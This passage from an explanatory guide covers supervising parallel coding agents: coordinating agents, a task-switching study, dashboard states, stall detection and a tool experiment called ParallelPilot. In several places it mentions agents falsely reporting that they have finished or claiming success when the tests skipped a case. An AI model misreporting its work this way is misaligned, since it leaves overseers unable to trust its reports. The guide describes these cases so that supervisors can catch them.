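She also needs access to the original reports. If an agent wrongly reports that it has finished, and the coordinating agent summarizes that report, the error becomes harder to spot. Each item should therefore link to the evidence in the session that did the work.

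The coordinating agent can also control the pace of questions. Julien Déramond maintains about ten open-source projects in his spare time. In *How I maintain my open source projects with Claude agents* (2026), he describes a "conductor" session that plans the work around the time he has for review and gives him one question at a time. This could avoid the pressure to empty the queue that McFarlane's players felt. The design has almost no track record, since Déramond had been using it for only four days when he published the post.

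With three agents on three unrelated tickets, the developer probably doesn't need any of this, since a coordinating agent is one more agent whose work she has to check. It becomes more attractive when she starts copying messages between sessions, as Groth did.

### Agents lose the thread too

Giving one agent all the tasks in a single session may seem simpler than coordinating several agents. *Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an agent has to leave a task unfinished and come back to it. The study used 200 programming tasks from 19 Python projects and split each task into several requests. In one run, the agent received all the requests for a task in a row. In the other, it also had to work on four other unfinished tasks from the same project in between. The researchers scored only the original task, using tests the agent couldn't see.

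All seven combinations of model and coding tool completed a smaller share of tasks when they had to switch between tasks. The average drop was 11.5 percentage points, with a range of 6 to 15. Claude Opus 5 fell from 53.5% to 41.5%. In the records, the agents confused the requirements of different tasks and lost track of what they had already done. They weren't overwriting their own work, because each task had its own copy of the files.

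Switching also increased token use. The work agents did after returning to the original task used 1.4 to 3 times as many tokens as the whole uninterrupted session, probably because the model had to keep processing a conversation full of other tasks.

The drop was larger when the other tasks involved different folders (14.9 points) than when they involved the same ones (8.1). This is surprising, since similar tasks should be easier to confuse. Working in the same folders may have taught the agent something useful about the code, but the two groups also contained different tasks, which could also explain the gap.

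The exact size of the drop may not carry over to ordinary work. Chang and colleagues chose the tasks partly by how agents had performed on them in earlier runs. They also allowed each session at most three extensions after a timeout, whether it contained one task or five, so some agents may have run out of time.

The researchers then built an add-on for OpenCode, a coding tool. It shows the model only the parts of the conversation that are relevant to the current task, and keeps a short record of each task's goal, progress and remaining work. They tested it with two models:

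| Tasks completed | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Without switching | 46.5% | 49.0% |
| With switching | 31.5% | 43.0% |
| With switching and relevant history | 42.5% | 46.5% |
| With switching, relevant history and task records | 47.0% | 48.5% |

The add-on recovered nearly all of the performance these two models had lost to switching. It is only a partial remedy, because the models still failed more than half the tasks, and the researchers didn't test it with the other five combinations.

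Switch-SWE tests task switching. No agent in it directed another, so we can't tell from its results whether Groth's or Zehentleitner's arrangement works. Both men gave each piece of building work to a separate session, which avoids the situation that caused the drop. The developer should also start a new session for the export ticket, even if the invoice agent is free.

The coordinating agent is more exposed because it follows many unfinished tasks in one conversation, though it is not yet known whether it loses track of them in the same way. As a precaution, it can keep a separate record of each task outside the conversation, as Groth's does on GitHub and Déramond's does in a small database. Once a day, the developer can ask it for the goal of every open task and compare the answers with her own notes. If two goals have started to blend, she should correct the record before any agent builds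 on it.

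## Building a dashboard that shows who needs attention

With three agents, the developer can do without a coordinating agent, but she still has to see which of them is waiting for her. On the morning she logged, a good dashboard would have looked like this at 9:45:

| Task | State | For | What is pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database upgrade | Needs you | 16 min | The connection to the model failed partway through. Restart the run? |
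| Slow tests | Possibly stalled | 30 min | Nothing new since the agent started a command at 9:15 |
| Refund totals | Ready for review | 8 min | The agent reports that it has finished. Nobody has checked the result |

In fact, she noticed none of them until 9:50 or later. A glance at this table would have told her about all three.

### One row for each task

Each row should stand for a task rather than a terminal, because one task may need several terminals, with an agent in one, a test server in another and a second agent reviewing the code in a third. A terminal can also close, or be reused for other work, before anyone has checked the result.

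Groth gives each of his agents one outcome, which he defines as "a result worth independently prioritizing and accepting". That is a good test of what deserves a row on the dashboard. Fixing refund totals would get a row, but running the billing tests wouldn't, since nobody would accept or reject a test run by itself. *High-level harnesses*, a guide from the software company Software Mansion, similarly advises managing the queue of results instead of each agent. Its example is Symphony, an OpenAI tool that watches an issue tracker and starts a Codex agent for each issue, so the list of tasks exists before any session does.

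A list of sessions updates itself, while a list of tasks that she maintains by hand will soon be out of date. The software should therefore link each session to a task when she starts the session, and keep the task's row until she accepts or drops the task, even if the session ends. That way, the question about the old export format, which she forgot because the agent changed no code, would have stayed on the screen as "ready for review".

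She also has to know what her dashboard leaves out. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's overview screen doesn't list a session that is open in another terminal until she sends it to the background, and helper agents that a session starts don't get their own rows.

### A few states, and how long each has lasted

Two states are worth separating only if she would do something different about them. Six are enough:

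| State | Meaning | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Needs you | A question, permission request or error has stopped the agent | Answers it |
| Possibly stalled | The agent has been silent, or has run, for longer than expected | Looks at the session |
| Ready for review | The agent reports that it has finished | Checks the result |
| Working | The agent is making progress in the expected time | Nothing |
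| Accepted | She has checked the result | Nothing |
| Unknown | The software can't tell | Opens the session |

Questions, permission requests and errors can share a state because the text beside it shows which one applies. The dashboard needs separate states for "ready for review" and "accepted", or people will mistake an agent's report that it has finished for a checked result. An "unknown" state is useful because software limited to the other five will sometimes label a stuck agent "working".

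Each row should show how long the task has been in its present state. Claude Code's overview instead shows the session's age, according to the current documentation, though Anthropic's announcement described each row as showing when the user last interacted with the session. Judged by age, a session that started three hours ago and asked a question a minute ago looks far more neglected than one that started 12 minutes ago and has been blocked for ten. The user sees the real waiting time only after opening a small preview panel.

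Rows that need the supervisor's attention should come first. Among these, tasks holding up a colleague should be at the top, followed by the rest in order of longest wait.

### The question in full, and a way in

The row should contain the whole question, with the choices and what depends on them: "Does a refund count in the month of the sale or the month of the repayment? This changes the monthly reports." She can then answer at once, or see that she needs to think and finish the paragraph she is writing first. If the row contains only "Agent needs input", she has to go and look for the question.

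Many tools shorten an agent's question. In Claude Code, a small AI model writes a one-line summary for each row, and the terminal cuts off whatever doesn't fit. The preview panel shows the exact question. A sample row in Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view* reads "double jump or wall climb?" That is enough for someone who was designing that part of the game a minute ago, but someone returning after an hour on other work would want the task's goal beside it.

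One click or key press should take the supervisor from an agent's row on the dashboard to the place in the session where the agent stopped. She needs this most for permission requests, where she has to see the exact command, and for finished work, where she wants the test output.

### Detecting a stall

A dashboard can easily show an agent as "working" because its process is running, even when it is getting nothing useful done. In *Long-running coding agents*, Adron Hall (2026) describes six sessions that could all show as "working" while two build the same feature, one waits for a test process that will never exit, and another keeps rewriting a file to satisfy an impossible instruction.

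The software can check for two signs. The first is inactivity, meaning no new output, file change or command for some time. A moving spinner doesn't count as output. The second is an overrun, when a task takes longer than she allowed for it. The hung test process would show up as inactivity. The agent that keeps rewriting a file is never inactive, so only an overrun would reveal it.

The inactivity limit should depend on what the agent is doing. Suppose the full test suite normally takes 8 minutes and has never taken more than 12. With a limit of 15 minutes, the dashboard would have marked the slow-tests session at 9:30, 26 minutes before she noticed it.

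Overruns are easy to spot in jobs that take a consistent amount of time. If a deployment takes two or three minutes, a ten-minute limit will almost never raise a false alarm. Agents' run times vary much more. If they follow the exponential distribution from the queueing model, with a mean of 12 minutes, 14% of healthy runs last more than 24 minutes, 5% more than 36, and 2% more than 48. She would need a limit of about 48 minutes to avoid frequent false alarms, and by then a stuck agent would have wasted most of an hour.

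Hall therefore also sets other limits, such as how many files an agent touches and how many approaches it tries. An agent on its fourth approach after 15 minutes is probably in trouble, while one that has spent 20 minutes on a slow test may be fine. He treats passing a limit as a reason to check on the agent, not to stop it. In a healthy long run, test results accumulate, the changes stay within the task, and the remaining work shrinks.

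### The five practices behind ParallelPilot

Long and colleagues built most of these ideas into one tool, ParallelPilot. They based it on five practices that they had found in their interviews with developers, which they call PILOT:

- **Planning.** Developers broke a large goal into smaller tasks, chose one to watch closely, and collected the files, constraints and success criteria that each agent would need.
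- **Isolating.** Most divided the work so that agents wouldn't touch each other's output. One found that letting sessions overlap in the same code took longer to sort out than doing the tasks in sequence.
- **Logging.** Half kept text files of decisions and results, which they read themselves and gave to the next session.
- **Observing.** Ten of the 14 arranged their windows so that they could see every active session at a glance.
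- **Triaging.** They worked out which session to deal with next, often by watching for a spinner to stop.

Only the last two concern the display. Good planning and isolation come earlier and prevent some of the events a dashboard would otherwise show.

### What ParallelPilot shows

The developer pastes her tickets into a planning view and attaches the code. An AI model then looks for two kinds of connection between the tasks. If one task needs another's result, it has to run after that task. If two tasks change the same file, they can run in either order but shouldn't run at the same time.

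In the researchers' example, one ticket fixes how a list of support tickets splits into pages, and another adds a button to export the list. Both change the same file, so the tool puts them one after the other in the same agent's window. A third ticket makes a program retry failed operations, and the tests for it have to wait until somebody decides how often it should retry.

The view shows these connections as a diagram beside a timeline, with three agents by default. The developer can drag tasks around or ask an assistant about alternatives. In the example, she asks whether more agents would finish sooner. The assistant replies that a fourth wouldn't reduce the number of rounds, so she stays with three. This answer is more useful than any she could get from fan-out, which ignores dependencies between tasks.

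While the agents work, the tool keeps three layers of log:

| Layer | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Raw records | Everything the agent and the developer wrote, and every action | Settling what really happened |
| Session memory | A few paragraphs on decisions, progress and important events | Picking up a task again |
| Tracking summary | One line and the main events | The card on the dashboard |

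A small AI model writes the upper two layers from the raw records, so nobody has to interrupt an agent for a recap.

The dashboard has three columns, "Done", "Running now" and "Next", with a card for each task. A card for a running task shows its status, the files the agent has touched and a one-line summary. Another model checks the logs for long periods of inactivity, errors and questions. When it finds any of these, the card turns yellow, blinks and shows a line explaining why. The developer clicks through to the original terminal to respond.

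When a task finishes, its card turns green and shows a prompt to check the result. The card moves to "Done" only when she confirms. Long and colleagues point out that the green card does not itself verify that the code is correct.

### The experiment

In August 2026, Long and colleagues tested ParallelPilot with 16 developers from their own company. Each developer worked on a small dating app and a small shopping app, using ParallelPilot for only one of them. Participants differed in which app they worked on with the tool and whether they used it first or second. Without the tool, they used GitHub Copilot, a coding agent, and could open several sessions, make plans and keep notes.

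Each application came with six tickets and a 20-minute limit. Two tickets required changes to the same file, two were independent, and in the other pair, one ticket depended on the other. One of the six also required a product decision, so that an agent would have a reason to ask.

The table shows averages, except for the third row. The last six rows are ratings from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot | Significant after correction? |
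|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 | Yes |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 | Yes |
| Developers who completed all six | 8 | 14 | Not tested |
| Minutes spent | 16.33 | 13.76 | Borderline |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 | Yes |
| Tracking the agents took mental effort | 4.63 | 2.75 | Yes |
| I noticed when agents finished or needed me | 3.63 | 6.19 | Yes |
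| I knew what each agent was working on | 4.00 | 5.06 | Borderline |
| I felt in control | 3.94 | 4.31 | No |
| My interventions redirected the agent | 3.94 | 4.13 | No |
| I trusted the output | 4.50 | 4.69 | No |

Throughput rose by 63%, and the true gain may be larger because 14 people ran out of tickets. The developers who finished all six tickets both times took 15.87 minutes without the tool and 12.43 with it, a saving of 22%. Judging from the totals, there were between six and eight of them, and they were probably the faster workers.

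Fourteen of the 16 participants preferred ParallelPilot to their usual setup, but it didn't clearly help them steer the agents. Ratings of control rose only slightly, in sharp contrast to the ratings for noticing, though with so few people the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement. Nine people saw no difference in how easy the output was to verify, four found it easier with ParallelPilot, and three found it easier without.

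The interviews suggest why. A developer can know that an agent has stopped without knowing what is wrong with its approach. Two participants said that checking each session by hand had refreshed their memory of what the agents were doing, and the dashboard removed the need for those checks. Another felt "a tendency to just keep going forward" and was less likely to inspect the work deeply. One of the two people who didn't prefer the tool admitted to "not thinking as hard" with it.

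This is a reason for the developer to keep doing some of the checking that a dashboard makes unnecessary. For example, before she opens a session, she could try to recall the agent's last decision and then compare her memory with the log.

### How much the display contributed

The experiment compared using the whole package with using none of it, so it can't show what the dashboard alone achieved. Long and colleagues looked for hints by comparing improvements in each person's ratings with improvements in their output. People whose ratings of planning and coordination rose more also tended to gain more in tickets completed (a correlation of 0.55) and tickets per minute (0.62). Those whose ratings of monitoring rose more tended to feel more efficient (0.62), but the researchers found no significant link between monitoring ratings and actual output.

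These correlations come from 16 people, and the researchers didn't correct them for the number of comparisons. They do suggest that the planning view may have produced much of the extra work, while the dashboard mainly made the work more pleasant.

Six of the eight people who used ParallelPilot first said they later applied its lessons when working without it, for instance by asking which tasks shared a file. So the developer can probably get part of the benefit today by giving an ordinary agent her tickets and asking which ones will conflict. However, one participant thought ParallelPilot planned parallel work better than Copilot did when it was just given all the context.

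Nobody in the experiment had to review or merge code. The researchers checked only that the changes existed, which is a much weaker test than whether a reviewer would accept them. At the measured rates, a ticket took about 3.7 minutes without the tool and 2.2 with it. If each ticket also needed 5 minutes of review, the totals would be 8.7 and 7.2 minutes, and the 63% gain would shrink to about 20%. With 15 minutes of review, it would be about 8%. The gain would be larger if better planning prevented merge conflicts that somebody would otherwise have to resolve.

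Twenty minutes is also too short for anybody to forget much. A dashboard and a good log should help most after a long break, such as lunch or a meeting. The experiment had no such breaks, so it may understate their value. Other conditions favored the dashboard. Participants had three screens and could keep the dashboard visible on one. They also had no other work, whereas the developer is trying to write a design document, perhaps on a laptop with room for one window. The blinking card that a participant noticed at once might stay hidden behind the developer's document for half an hour, or break her concentration if she kept it in view.

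All the participants worked at the company that built the tool, and they knew which version was new. This could have raised their ratings, though it is less likely to explain the difference in completed tickets. The study also didn't compare ParallelPilot with another dashboard, so the result supports using some organised system over none, but doesn't show whether ParallelPilot is better than the products developers can already install.

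### What current products show

The next table draws on the makers' documentation. OpenAI's pages date from June 2026, so its app may have changed since. Herdr is an open-source program that runs many agents in terminals, and Warp is a terminal with agents built in.

| Product | States it shows | When it notifies | A gap to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Working, needs input, idle, completed, failed, stopped | A background session needs input, finishes or fails, while the overview is open | The time on the row isn't the time spent waiting |
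| Codex app | Running, waiting for input, ready for review | A task finishes or needs approval while the app is in the background | By default, no notification while the app is in front |
| Herdr (terminal app) | Working, blocked, done, idle, unknown | An agent finishes or needs the user | An unfamiliar prompt can appear as idle |
| Warp | For helper agents: in progress, succeeded, blocked, failed, error, cancelled | The main agent finishes, makes a request or hits an error | Helper agents send no notifications of their own |

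OpenAI's *Codex app features* explains that users can turn the Codex app's notifications off or have them appear even when the app is in front. The second setting suits someone who keeps several tasks open in one window, because a task she isn't viewing may need her attention while she is using the app.

The three Codex states in the table come from an optional floating overlay, an animated pet that stays visible over other programs. According to OpenAI's *Codex app settings*, it shows the active task with a short line on its progress. This signal is close to ideal for the developer, since she can see it from her document without switching windows. But in a forum post, *Codex approval requests should trigger mobile push notifications*, a user complained that approval requests were too easy to miss on a phone, and asked for a push notification and a lasting "Waiting for approval" label in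 the task list. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but the label is a sensible request because the agent stays blocked after a notification disappears.

Warp leaves helper agents out of its notifications so that their constant status changes don't clutter the list. It shows their states above the conversation and on a separate page. This is reasonable as long as the main agent passes on any question that a helper can't settle.

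### How the software knows the state

Status displays can be wrong, and the errors depend on how the software detects what an agent is doing. Herdr's *Agents* explains that, for most agents, Herdr compares the text at the bottom of the terminal with known patterns. It marks an agent as blocked only when it recognises an approval request or a question. If nothing matches, it shows a supported agent as idle.

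This strictness avoids false alarms, but its mistakes are harmful because a blocked agent can appear to need nothing. According to Herdr, a script that relies on the wrong status could even type into an approval prompt. Showing "unknown" whenever the screen is unfamiliar would be safer. Herdr has an "unknown" state, but if it recognises the agent and not the screen, it shows "idle" instead.

According to *How to manage coding agents with Herdr*, Herdr's newer engine instead stores whatever status a program reports and never infers it from the screen. This avoids the problem of unfamiliar screens, but an agent that crashes can't report the crash. Superset's *Agent Status & Notifications* describes a similar fault. If a user forces an agent to quit, its workspace may keep showing it as running until the user clears the status by hand.

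*Herdr Adds the Agent State tmux Never Had*, a sceptical post written without running Herdr, notes that documentation describes a design but not its "hit rate". None of the makers' pages cited for the products in the table reports how often the displayed state is right.

### Names, colours and symbols

After his bad week with six agents, Snijder began giving every Claude Code session a recognisable name and its own colour. This turned out to be the most useful of his three new rules, though he had thought of it as a cosmetic trick. He writes that switching between two sessions now takes him a second instead of half a minute of searching. He can also restart a session using its name instead of the long code that Claude Code generates.

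At the same time, he cut his limit to two agents, so part of the improvement may come from fewer windows to search. The saving is also modest for someone in the developer's position. If she spends half a minute of her 2-minute recall searching, names and colours would reduce each request from 6 minutes to 5.5. With two agents making about six requests an hour, she would save 3 minutes an hour, which is still worth a few seconds of typing.

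Colours can also mislead. In Claude Code, the colour she chooses tints the session's name, while the icon's colour shows its state: yellow for needs input, green for completed, red for failed. If she makes the invoice session red, she may glance at it and think it has failed, so blue and purple are safer for names. She should also rely on the words as well as the colours, particularly if she has trouble telling red from green.

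Groth put symbols in his session titles. One showed the session's purpose, such as a bug for a repair or a magnifying glass for research. A coloured circle showed whether the session needed his attention: green if a change was ready for his decision, yellow if the agent needed input, and red if it was stuck. He later dropped the circles because the Claude app already showed each session's state.

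He kept the symbols that show a task's purpose, and his current titles look like "Fix Library sync" with a bug symbol in front. This is a good use of titles because only the person or agent who named a task can supply its purpose. Software can already detect that a session is waiting, and if the title repeats that status, the two will eventually disagree.

### Testing a dashboard

The developer can test any dashboard in a week while she does her ordinary work. The test won't be useful if she sits and watches the screen, because any dashboard would pass.

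She first needs events whose timing she doesn't know, so a colleague can write a script that starts harmless sessions at random moments. Depending on the session, the agent asks a question after a few minutes, requests permission for a command, launches a command that never returns, or reports success although the tests skipped a case. The test should also cover the weak points that the makers' documentation describes: a closed overview screen, an agent that somebody has forced to quit, an unusual prompt, and a helper agent that gets stuck.

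To measure how long it takes to find a blocked agent, the supervisor starts a timer when she turns to the dashboard and stops it once she can name the blocked task and what it needs. On alternate days, she does the same with only her terminal windows. If she still has to open two or three sessions to find the right one on dashboard days, the dashboard's rows contain too little information.

**Events missed.** At the end of each day, she compares the session histories with what she noticed. A blocked agent counts as missed if she didn't know about it within 10 minutes, the limit she set for ordinary questions. She also counts false alarms, because a dashboard could avoid missing events by flagging everything. Twenty planted events can reveal a bad dashboard, but they are too few to show that one is reliable. Even if she catches all 20, the true rate of missed events could be as high as 14%.

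To test how easily she can reach the evidence behind a green status, the supervisor picks a green row and times how long it takes to get the full test output for the version she would merge. She also has to know what green means, which varies by tool. In Claude Code, a green icon means the task finished successfully, while a green number on the same row means the automatic checks on a proposed change have passed and no review is blocking it. In ParallelPilot, green means only that the agent reports it has finished.

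The planted false success matters most. If she accepts it because the row is green, she is approving bad work faster because of the dashboard. She should then link the row to the test output and have the row show "ready for review" until she has opened that output.
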